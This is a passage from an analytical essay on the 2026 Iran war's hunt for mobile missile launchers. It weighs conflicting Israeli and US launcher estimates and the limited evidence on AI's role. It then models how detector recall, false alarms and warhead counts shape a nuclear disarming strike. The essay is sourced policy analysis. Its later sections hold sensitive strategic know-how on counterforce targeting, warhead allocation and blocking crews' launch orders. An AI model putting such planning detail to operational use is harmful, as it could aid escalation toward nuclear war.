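The second war lasted 40 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. Most of the figures come from officials speaking to reporters. Israeli officers provided early figures for *Half of Iran’s missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours* (Jewish News) and *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (Shoval, 2026). *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) repeats a Bloomberg report from mid-March. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) gives CNN's account of American and Israeli views in early April. *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* (Chomsky) reports what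 American officials told CBS after the ceasefire. The May estimate comes from a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Israeli military | about 200 destroyed, roughly half | Jewish News |
| 6 March | Israeli military | over 60% out of action, 100 to 200 left | Shoval |
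| 12 March | Israeli military | about two-thirds destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% left, not counting buried launchers | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | US intelligence | about 50% left, perhaps counting buried launchers | Britzky and colleagues |
| After the ceasefire | Israeli military | about 330 of 470 destroyed or disabled | Chomsky |
| After the ceasefire | Israeli military, a lower count | about 280 of 470 destroyed or disabled | QOSHE |
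| After the ceasefire | US intelligence | about 60% left | Chomsky |
| Early May | US intelligence | about 70% left | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The number of launchers Israel claimed rose little after the second week. Israel had already claimed more than 300 by 9 March, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026), and its highest figure a month later was only about 330. The Yeshiva World's *Despite Crushing Blow to Iran’s Missile Arsenal, IDF Warns Barrage on Israel* describes the reason given in an Israeli assessment from March. Israel had wrecked the big missile bases, and the 100 to 150 launchers that remained might be scattered over a country several times the size of France.

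The American government rejects the higher estimates of how many launchers survived. In May a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, about a CIA assessment that Iran had kept about three-quarters of its mobile launchers. Cooper replied that the published numbers were inaccurate, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school.

Later reports point towards recovery. CNN found in satellite images that Iran had reopened 50 of 69 blocked tunnel entrances at 18 underground complexes, Haredim 10's *CNN Investigation* (2026) reported on 31 May. In August, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israeli defence officials were shocked by how fast Iran was rebuilding. The only later launcher count is weak evidence. In October, Al-Manar (2026), the television station of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, cited an Israeli channel as saying that Iran had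 nearly as many launchers as before the war.

The newest estimates, from November, cover missiles but not launchers. *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that American intelligence puts the stock at 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, with low confidence. Israeli officials put it at more than 1,500, and a Western official at 1,700 or more, with up to 50 new ones a month. These figures are a poor guide to how many missiles survived the spring, because they include later production. *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026) says Russia has reportedly supplied more as well, and notes that the White House disputes the findings.

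### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the April gap disappears once the launchers shut in tunnels are treated separately. Israel counted them as disabled. The American figures probably counted them as surviving. Working from Israel's own numbers gives both answers:

| Israeli count of 470 launchers | Destroyed | Shut in tunnels | Able to fire | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher count of losses | 230 | 100 | 140 (30%) | 240 (51%) |
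| Lower count of losses | 200 | 80 | 190 (40%) | 270 (57%) |

The last column is close to the American estimates of 50 and 60 percent, so the two governments may have roughly agreed on how many launchers they had destroyed but disagreed about how to classify the rest.

A launcher behind a collapsed entrance cannot fire until someone digs it out. Jonathan Ruhe, quoted in JINSA's *Buried But Not Out, Iran’s Ballistic Missiles Remain Potent Threat Despite Airstrikes*, says that striking entrances blocks a site completely, but only temporarily. The Times reported that the Pentagon was short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, so it sealed many entrances instead of trying to destroy whole sites. The Pentagon knew that this left the contents intact. By early May, American agencies judged that Iran had got back into roughly 90 percent of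 its underground missile facilities.

Digging out launchers can't explain the May figure of 70 percent, though. Seventy percent of 470 is 329, and Israel's numbers leave only 240 to 270 even if every trapped launcher was recovered. Short-range launchers could account for the difference. Israel's statements mostly concerned the long-range systems that threaten its own territory, while Iran kept larger reserves of short-range missiles for use against the Gulf states. If the American estimate also covered 200 to 300 short-range launchers, all undamaged, the share left would be 70 percent. If some were damaged, the estimate would have to include more of them. This is only a possible explanation, because analysts have no reliable figure for Iran's reserve of truck-mounted launchers.

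New and repaired launchers may account for part of it too. Iran has restarted limited production of launch platforms from surviving components, according to an Israeli report that The Algemeiner (2026) summarised in late May. Iran builds many launchers on civilian chassis, so it can replace them more easily than Russia could replace its own. But in March Sam Lair, a missile researcher quoted in The Irish Times, doubted that Iran could improvise many during a war.

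Israel's count of destroyed launchers may include some that were not useful targets. The old Scud launcher in the 2025 video was real but useless as a target. Israel also bombed two F-14 fighters in June 2025 that FPRI describes as unserviceable or dummies. Neither side has published a count of decoy launchers in either war. If, for example, a fifth of the 230 launchers that Israel counted as destroyed were decoys, obsolete or already wrecked, the share not destroyed would rise from 51 to 61 percent.

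Pilots can usually see a loaded launcher burn in the open, but they can't see what happened to one under a collapsed roof, so whether it is counted as destroyed depends on how much proof the analyst requires. James Devine, a political scientist quoted in The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026), contrasts claims that the strikes destroyed 60 to 70 percent of launchers and missiles with conservative estimates, in which only about 30 percent could be confirmed destroyed.

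Missile counts have been just as unstable. At the start of April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. Three weeks later the IDF estimated about 1,000. Officials on every side, including those who leak anonymously, have reasons to overstate or understate the numbers. But counting the missiles is also difficult. Jim Lamson, who analysed Iran's military for the CIA, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such work "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

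### Where the hunters caught the launchers

Israel and the United States found many launchers without the kind of wide search that tests a detector. Iran kept much of its force in "missile cities", tunnel networks under mountains, and both countries knew their positions before the war. Israel claimed about 200 launchers on the first day of the 2026 war, and most of those were probably in or near these bases.

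In 2026 drones watched about a dozen known underground sites and struck other launchers as they emerged, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) reports that launchers were also hit leaving their tunnels in 2025, when Iran's air defences could not cover them. The attackers also seem to have collapsed some entrances to force crews to use the few that drones were watching.

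This method avoids the base-rate problem. Suppose an attacker watches one square kilometre around each of the 69 entrances that CNN studied. That area contains 6,900 of the patches used in the launcher example, so a detector that wrongly flags one patch in 1,000 would raise about seven false alarms per look. Searching all of Iran, about 1.6 million square kilometres, with the same detector would raise about 160,000.

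Launchers that got past the drones gave away their positions when they fired. The Irish Times describes the launch sequence. Five to ten soldiers load the missile and enter its data underground, which can take as little as an hour. At a launch site they have prepared and trained on, they can set up and fire in about ten minutes, but on a roadside or in a field it may take up to half an hour longer. The missile leaves 15 to 20 seconds after someone presses the button. Satellites then spot the heat and pass the position to drones and jets already overhead. The coalition also had launch warnings in 1991, but it lacked an armed aircraft close enough, with a good enough view, to use them.

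The evidence is thinnest on the launchers that Iran dispersed into barns and thickets and under bridges, which is the case closest to a search for nuclear launchers. Videos show the attackers destroying some concealed launchers, and trucks that bring new missiles can reveal a hiding place. FPRI also reports that in 2025 drones found and hit launchers, sometimes shortly before they could fire, and that one aircraft came upon soldiers loading launchers. JNS's *Israel is degrading Iran's capabilities, but the ballistic missile threat persists* reported during the 2025 war that Israeli jets needed a lot of refuelling to stay and look for launchers.

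Nobody has published how many launchers the hunters caught in each of these ways. Israel's count slowed after the first ten days, which suggests that dispersed launchers were much harder to find, but it isn't a clean test. Two of CNN's sources said more launchers had not been lost mainly because Iran could keep them underground, and the survival of those launchers doesn't show how well drones and software find launchers hidden in places like barns. The same sources also said that crews had succeeded in firing and moving away.

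### What AI contributed

The firmest public statement about AI comes from a court filing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that American forces had used AI in the Iran war to strike 2,000 separate targets with over 2,000 munitions in 96 hours (Schogol 2026, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). That is 500 targets a day, compared with a campaign average of roughly 330.

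Stanley's figure does not show how many of the targets were launchers. Even if all 470 launchers in Israel's count had been among the 2,000, about three-quarters of the targets would have been something else, such as command posts, factories and air defences. The figure also does not show what the software did. Former commanders told Schogol that AI matters mostly because it gets through information faster. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command until 2019, recalled that his analysts had often left much of what they collected unused. Software that sorts reports and matches weapons to known sites would raise the number of strikes even if it found no hidden launchers.

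Speed also does not correct an outdated target list. On the first day of the war an American missile hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed an estimated 156 people, most of them children. According to press accounts of the preliminary findings, summarised by Medill, officers had used outdated intelligence to work out coordinates for what they thought was a military base. Those accounts do not establish whether AI played any part.

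To isolate AI's contribution to the launcher hunt, an outsider would need to know how many launchers software flagged first, how many false alarms analysts rejected, and how many launchers fired without having been detected. Neither government has released any of these figures, and the videos they did release show only successes. Every missile Iran fired came from a launcher that nobody stopped in time, but the cause could have been a missed detection by the software, an analyst's mistake or a drone that arrived late.

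We can't infer AI's effect from the results because too much else changed at once. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, attributes the results to Iran's decision to store missiles in large bunkers, the drones that flew over Iran almost unhindered, and the attackers' prior knowledge of bases and dispersal routes. He doesn't mention AI. I think these factors would explain most of the improvement over 1991 even if the image recognition had been mediocre, though the public record isn't enough to confirm this.

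### Fewer missiles, but never none

Hoffmann makes the best case that the hunt succeeded. In his view, Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers at scale, and the 2026 campaign was doing so again. Iranian fire fell steeply. According to This is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact*, Iran launched about 80 missiles at Israel on the first day of the 2026 war, 60 on the second, 30 on the third, and then 10 to 20 a day. It fired as many as 165 at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and 7 on the following Thursday. JINSA calculated that Iran's total daily fire was falling about three times faster than in June 2025.

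Smaller salvos matter a great deal to a defender with limited interceptors. Hoffmann also thought that Iran's launches had become less coordinated, with small units acting on orders given in advance. That would be damage limitation, and it came from strikes on launchers, bases and commanders together.

The opposing case starts from how little the launch rate changed after its steep fall. JINSA had forecast that Iran could lose the ability to fire its medium-range missiles at Israel within days or a week, but Iran was still firing them a month later. It launched 10 to 20 missiles a day at Israel in the 37 days after the fall, or roughly 370 to 740 in total, compared with about 170 in the first three days. Paul Iddon reports in The New Arab that Iran's missile and drone attacks on the Emirates increased in the last ten days before the ceasefire, which would be odd for a force running out of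 launchers.

A low rate of fire is also a poor measure of how many launchers are left. If each launcher fired once a day, 20 would be enough to sustain the later rate, and Iran had somewhere between 100 and 300. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Express Tribune, suggested that Iran was saving launchers by slowing down and relying more on drones. Early in the war, Israeli security officials told ministers that Iran was keeping some missile systems underground for "the day after", according to All Israel News. In June, after Iran had dug out and restored its missile force, it attacked Israel with only 11 missiles, Israel's Channel 13 (2026) reported.

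The essay *Square Peg in a Round Hole* goes further and treats the Iran campaign as a repeat of the V-weapon and Scud hunts, which seems too strong. Some kills were confirmed on video, and even the conservative figure of 30 percent is far from the result of a campaign with no confirmed kills. The hunt made attacks on Israel and the Gulf states fewer and smaller, which matters a lot in a conventional war. But by every estimate made at the ceasefire, Iran still had well over a hundred launchers, and within weeks it had a good many more.

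### How a nuclear strike would differ

A disarming strike would have only hours, whereas these campaigns lasted 12 and 40 days. Even on the best single day on record, the first of the 2026 war, about half the launchers survived by Israel's own claim. Many later kills depended on launchers coming out to fire, which would be too late in a disarming strike. Drones could circle over Iran because its air defences had collapsed, but an attacker could not expect that over Russia or China at the start of a war. Israel could also tolerate 10 to 20 conventional missiles a day while its interceptors stopped most of them.

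Some differences would help the nuclear attacker. By the published counts, Russia and China each have fewer road-mobile intercontinental launchers than the number of launchers Israel counted in Iran. A nuclear warhead could do far more damage to a tunnel entrance than the small bombs Israel used, and the attacker would not need to ration bunker-busters. Even a temporary seal would stop the launchers inside from firing immediately, though the owner could dig them out and retaliate later.

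Iran responded differently to surprise attacks in the two wars. In June 2025, with its missile commanders dead, it took eighteen hours to launch a ballistic missile. In February 2026, having already experienced one such attack, it fired barrages at Israel and several Gulf states on the first day.

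## What a disarming strike would demand of the search

On the best day of its campaigns against Iran, Israel claimed to have put about half the launchers out of action, far short of what a disarming strike would need. How many launchers would survive such a strike depends on the detector's recall, the weapons, and how many places the attacker can hit.

### From recall to surviving missiles

Suppose a country has 100 launchers. The search finds each one 95 percent of the time, and a single weapon destroys a launcher that the search has found 90 percent of the time. On average, the number left is:

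survivors = 100 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5

The search missed five of these survivors. It found the other nine or ten, but the weapons failed to destroy them. Sending two weapons at each target destroys most of those. If the weapons fail independently, a pair destroys its target 99 percent of the time and the number of survivors drops to about 6. A third weapon brings it to 5.1, but extra weapons can never bring it below 5.

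If a search finds each launcher with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. An attacker who wanted a 90 percent chance of finding them all would need a recall of about 99.9 percent, since 0.999^100 is about 0.9.

| Recall | Chance of missing none | Survivors, one weapon each | Survivors, two weapons each | Chance that none survive, two weapons each |
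|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14.5 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 37% | 10.9 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 33% |

The Missouri team's detector found 99.7 percent of the air-defence launchers in its test images, close to the rate in the table's bottom row, but those launchers were at air-defence sites. The best radar network correctly identified fewer than half the vehicles in unfamiliar scenes.

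### When the misses come together

These figures are calculated as if the outcome for each launcher were independent of the others. Real misses often have a common cause, which can raise or lower the odds.

Suppose the detector's recall is 99.9 percent nine times out of ten, but the tenth time the crews have brought out a new kind of net and recall falls to 50 percent. Average recall is still about 95 percent, but the chance of missing none is now 81 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if recall were always 95 percent. There is also a one in ten chance that about 50 launchers survive. The attacker would badly want to know beforehand which case it was in, and peacetime tests can't show that if the crews keep their nets in storage until a crisis.

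The search may also tend to miss the same launchers. If it is certain to find 90 launchers but has only a 50 percent chance of finding each of the ten parked in deep valleys, average recall is again 95 percent. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.1 percent, lower than if each launcher had an independent 95 percent chance of being found.

Weapons can also fail for the same reason. If the launcher has driven away, a second warhead aimed at the same point doesn't help, and the number of survivors stays closer to 15 than to 6.

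Fetter and Sankaran give an example of a shared failure that appeared only in war. In 1991 Scuds broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the tracking software of the Patriot missile defence system. The software needed eleven modifications before the system worked against the Scuds. Nobody could make such repairs during a disarming strike.

### Hitting every flag

An attacker with enough weapons doesn't need to know which flagged places hold real launchers, because it can strike them all. In the launcher example, that means striking 10,095 places. Fetter and Sankaran cite a separate estimate of similar scale, in which software that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, or 10,000 for a force of 100.

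Kallenborn put the number of deployed American warheads at over 1,750 in 2019, but many would have targets other than mobile launchers. Two warheads for each of China's 350 or so new silos would use 700. That leaves about 1,050 for launchers, submarine bases, airfields and command posts, assuming none are held back to deter Russia.

The attacker can use fewer warheads than there are flags, because one warhead may cover several. Li's 100-kiloton warhead covers about 26 square kilometres, an area that contains two or three flags on average in the example. But about 4,700 such warheads, in an overlapping pattern, would cover the entire 100,000 square kilometres without any search. If the 10,095 flags were scattered at random, only about one in nine of those aim points would have no flag near it. A search that produced so many flags would therefore save the attacker roughly 500 of the 4,700 warheads.

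A stricter threshold leaves fewer places to hit, but more launchers survive. The table uses the same bell-curve scores as before, with one weapon for each flagged place and a 90 percent chance that it destroys a launcher there.

| False-alarm rate per patch | Places to hit | Launchers surviving | Extra places to hit for each extra launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 59 | 55.9 | – |
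| 1 in 100,000 | 168 | 38.8 | about 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,085 | 23.5 | about 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,095 | 14.5 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,099 | 10.9 | about 25,000 |

With about 1,050 warheads, the attacker would be near the middle row, and about 23 launchers would survive. It could do slightly better with more warheads, but beyond that point it would do better to aim a second warhead at each flagged place before loosening the threshold. The second round would use about 140 warheads for each extra launcher destroyed, compared with about 1,000 if the attacker loosened the threshold.

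Smaller warheads would spare more civilians, but the attacker would need to know much more precisely where the launchers are. In the long essay on disarming strikes, pimpale argues that very accurate, low-yield weapons could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for leaders to contemplate. A 5-kiloton warhead can destroy a silo if it lands within about 50 metres. But blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so against a truck the same warhead would reach only about 1.1 kilometres and cover about a seventh of the area that the larger warhead would. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would leave that circle in under two minutes.

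### The minutes before impact

All of this assumes that the launchers stay where the search found them. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and the owner's satellites may detect them at launch. If the launchers start moving on that warning, the attacker has to cover everywhere they could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several warheads, and up to a dozen, for a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them.

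The attacker would have to fire at false flags as well as real ones. Even at the strict threshold of one false alarm in 100,000, firing a dozen warheads at each of the 168 flags would take 2,016 warheads, more than Kallenborn's count of the whole deployed force. The search would also have missed 32 launchers.

Updating the missiles in flight would solve much of this problem, but Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not fitted its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Current ballistic warheads also can't manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight.

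The other way to save time is to fire from closer in. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a submarine's missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the launcher's crew took longer than that to get the warning and drive off, one warhead per flag would be enough.

Drones could also reduce the number of warheads needed, since a drone can look at a flagged object before attacking it. Kallenborn expects cheap autonomous drones to make such searches possible in large numbers. But most drones fly slower than sound, and Russia and China could shoot many of them down. The essay by pimpale suggests gaining time by cutting the missile crews' communications. The attacker would destroy the satellites the crews rely on and use nuclear explosions to block long-range radio, which might keep launch orders from reaching the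 crews for a few hours. This works only if the crews have no authority to fire on their own.

### Launchers still in their garages

If a strike without warning caught the launchers in their garrisons, as pimpale proposes, the attacker might not need to hunt for them, and the detector's recall and false-alarm rate would hardly matter.

This is a serious objection, because a force that relies on dispersal is protected only once it has dispersed. The owner can easily answer it in part by keeping a few launchers on patrol. If 5 out of 100 are on patrol, a perfect strike on the garrisons leaves 5 survivors, as many as a detector with 95 percent recall would miss in a fully dispersed force. Finding those 5 would also be much harder than finding 100, because the detector in the launcher example would raise about 5 true flags among 10,000 false ones.

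According to pimpale, the attacker must also locate the submarines at sea and destroy the silos before their owner can fire on warning, which he thinks takes leaders at least 15 minutes. He sets aside whether any government would want to do this in peacetime, but notes that American leaders had a clear nuclear advantage in the 1950s and recoiled from the expected deaths. Loss observes that no country has ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal.

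A crisis is the more worrying case, because the launchers are still in their garrison but might leave at any moment. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who could see preparations to disperse might be tempted to strike before the launchers left. Image recognition is well suited to spotting these preparations, because the garrison doesn't move, analysts have years of pictures of it, and the base-rate problem almost disappears. The owner then has to choose between sending its launchers out early, which may look like preparation for an attack, and leaving them where the enemy can hit them. Sensors could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if they never find a hidden launcher.

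### The argument over whether AI breaks deterrence

Lieber and Press calculated that sensors could keep most of North Korea's roads in view, and wrote in 2017 that "concealment is under great duress". People who study AI have since joined the debate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will break the framework that has kept the superpowers from total war. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike, while Geist expects AI to add to the fog of war.

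Pimpale makes the most detailed recent case that concealment could fail, and his argument is mainly economic. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side buying interceptors must spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. He expects AI to cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, interceptors and missiles for a disarming strike, while its rival still paid the old prices.

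His figures come from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and building and flying 31 to 51 percent. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of building and flying to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that the price of components also includes a lot of engineering labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 while its parts cost a few thousand. That helps his case for small production runs, but a fleet of thousands already spreads its design costs over many satellites, so free design would save less on each one.

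Even if design were cheap, satellites would still have to be built and launched, and pimpale thinks new ones would take at least a year or two.

That delay matters because a defender can hide trucks faster than an attacker can build a satellite fleet. Pimpale estimates that tunnels of metal mesh and opaque cloth over remote roads would take weeks to months to build and would block radar and cameras. He therefore stresses secrecy, and suggests building radar into the next generation of communication satellites without announcing it. His best point is that a defender forced into sealed, ventilated tunnels might save its launchers, but they would no longer be a cheap way to protect a force. Such tunnels would resemble the shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

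Opponents of this view doubt that an attacker could be confident enough to strike. In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the American policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that an attacker would have to find every submarine, silo and road-mobile launcher at the same moment, and that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani doubted that a president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Both accepted that AI ability might jump too quickly for the other side to respond.

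The doubt they describe would be reasonable. A leader who knew only that average recall was 95 percent could not tell whether the chance of finding every launcher was 81 percent or 0.6 percent. Better tests would narrow that range, but as Loss argues, only a real war can fully validate the detector. Leaders therefore could not be certain before a strike, though they might not always insist on certainty.

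### When an imperfect strike looks good enough

Loss is a sceptic, but he accepts that AI might give leaders a "good enough" capability if they believed a nuclear attack on their country was imminent. They would then be comparing a disarming strike with an enemy attack instead of with peace.

A simple calculation shows how a better search affects that choice. Suppose leaders think there is some chance that the enemy is about to fire all 100 of its missiles, and expect it to fire any that survive a first strike. With 95 percent recall and one weapon per launcher, 14.5 missiles survive on average, so striking first lowers the expected number of incoming missiles only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 14.5 percent. With two weapons per launcher, that threshold falls to 6 percent, and if recall also rises to 99 percent, to 2 percent.

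Better detection therefore lowers the level of fear at which an attack seems worthwhile, which makes a false warning more dangerous. The calculation leaves out several reasons to wait. Striking first makes nuclear war certain. The first few warheads to hit cities do more harm than later ones, so cutting the number from 100 to 14 cuts the damage by less than 86%. The enemy might also have planned to fire only part of its force, and it may have submarines that would survive the strike.

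A disarming strike is much more likely to succeed against a small arsenal. With 95 percent recall and two weapons per launcher, the chance that no launcher survives is 0.2 percent for a force of 100 launchers, 29 percent for 20 and 54 percent for 10. Discussing the North Korean scenario that Lieber and Press used, Loss notes that the nine-axle truck for the country's Hwasong-15 intercontinental missile can't cross much of the terrain, which confines it to the roads.

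North Korea also has over 200 shorter-range launchers, and at the same rates about 12 would survive. Loss cites a 2019 estimate of up to 60 North Korean warheads. If all 60 were spread at random over 200 launchers, three or four of the surviving launchers would carry one, with South Korea and Japan in range. An American president might judge the danger to American cities tolerable while the danger to allied cities remained severe. Fetter and Sankaran also think North Korea could get Russian or Chinese help in fooling American software.

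Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles, and pimpale thinks it is what makes the scheme viable. He puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If those chances were independent, firing seven interceptors at each of six surviving missiles would give the attacker a 98 percent chance of stopping them all. Against 15 survivors, the attacker would have about three interceptors for each, and an average of one or two missiles would get through.

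Those calculations overstate how well the defence would perform, because they assume one warhead per missile and no decoys. If each of the 6 missiles carried three warheads, almost three warheads would get through on average. A decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the rest. The surviving missiles might also carry glide vehicles, which fly at altitudes of 40 to 50 kilometres. American midcourse interceptors can't engage anything below 100 kilometres.

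For a larger force, pimpale would rely on about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. He points out that launchers are good targets for this because each typically fires a single missile. Fetter and Sankaran think such a defence might be possible against a small country like North Korea, but they know of no workable design against missiles fired from deep inside Russia or China. So a strike that looks good enough is much more plausible against a small, poorly defended arsenal than against a large one, and AI does little to change which countries have which.

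### What fear of the search does

A state may act as if its missiles can be found even when they can't. Loss writes that nuclear planners work from worst cases. The United States keeps its silo-based missiles partly because its submarines might one day become vulnerable, and Russia and China object to American missile defences because of what those defences could become. When the United States placed a missile defence battery in South Korea against North Korean missiles, China protested that it might help to tell Chinese warheads from decoys. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* builds a framework on the same idea, in which both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries take.

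States can have the same fear about their submarines. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. A state that lost faith in its submarines would depend more on its truck-mounted missiles.

Alert levels would probably change first. A government that fears a strike on its garrisons can mount warheads on missiles in peacetime, keep crews ready to fire, or send launchers on permanent patrol. Loss expects North Korea to store warheads with their missiles and keep its forces on high alert. Each step makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed and an accidental launch more likely.

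Launch authority is harder to adjust safely. An attacker might kill the leaders or cut their communications, so a government may let officers in the field decide to fire. Loss worries that this, combined with pressure to use the weapons before losing them, could turn a containable Korean crisis into a nuclear war. Missile defence adds to the pressure, because a large first salvo has a better chance of getting a warhead through than scattered launches. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarises an analysis by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says that states worried about AI-based attacks on their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch, and some may automate the decision. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses how automation could make nuclear threats more credible. For the same reason, it would be dangerous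 in a false alarm.

Arsenals would probably grow as well. A state with 100 launchers, facing 95 percent recall and one weapon per launcher, could expect 14 or 15 to survive. If the attacker had two weapons per launcher, the state would need about 240 launchers for the same number to survive. If recall also rose to 99 percent, it would need about 730. Decoys and tunnels would cost less, but a government that did not know how good the enemy's detector was might buy both and add launchers too. Pimpale expects this kind of build-up to fail against a rival with a large AI lead, since the rival could add weapons more cheaply, and he thinks the weaker state might then try to sabotage the rival's AI. A treaty limiting satellites or interceptors might help both sides, but he doubts that the leading state would sign one.

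The effects can also spread to countries that were not the target. Loss describes a chain in which North Korea adds missiles, the United States adds the means to destroy them, and those means begin to threaten China's smaller force. American assurances would make little difference, because China has to plan for what the weapons could do.

Permanent patrols are in one respect the least dangerous of these responses, because launchers that are already hidden can wait for orders. But the patrols put nuclear warheads on public roads, and they would give the attacker a steady supply of pictures of dispersed launchers, which it now lacks for training its detectors.
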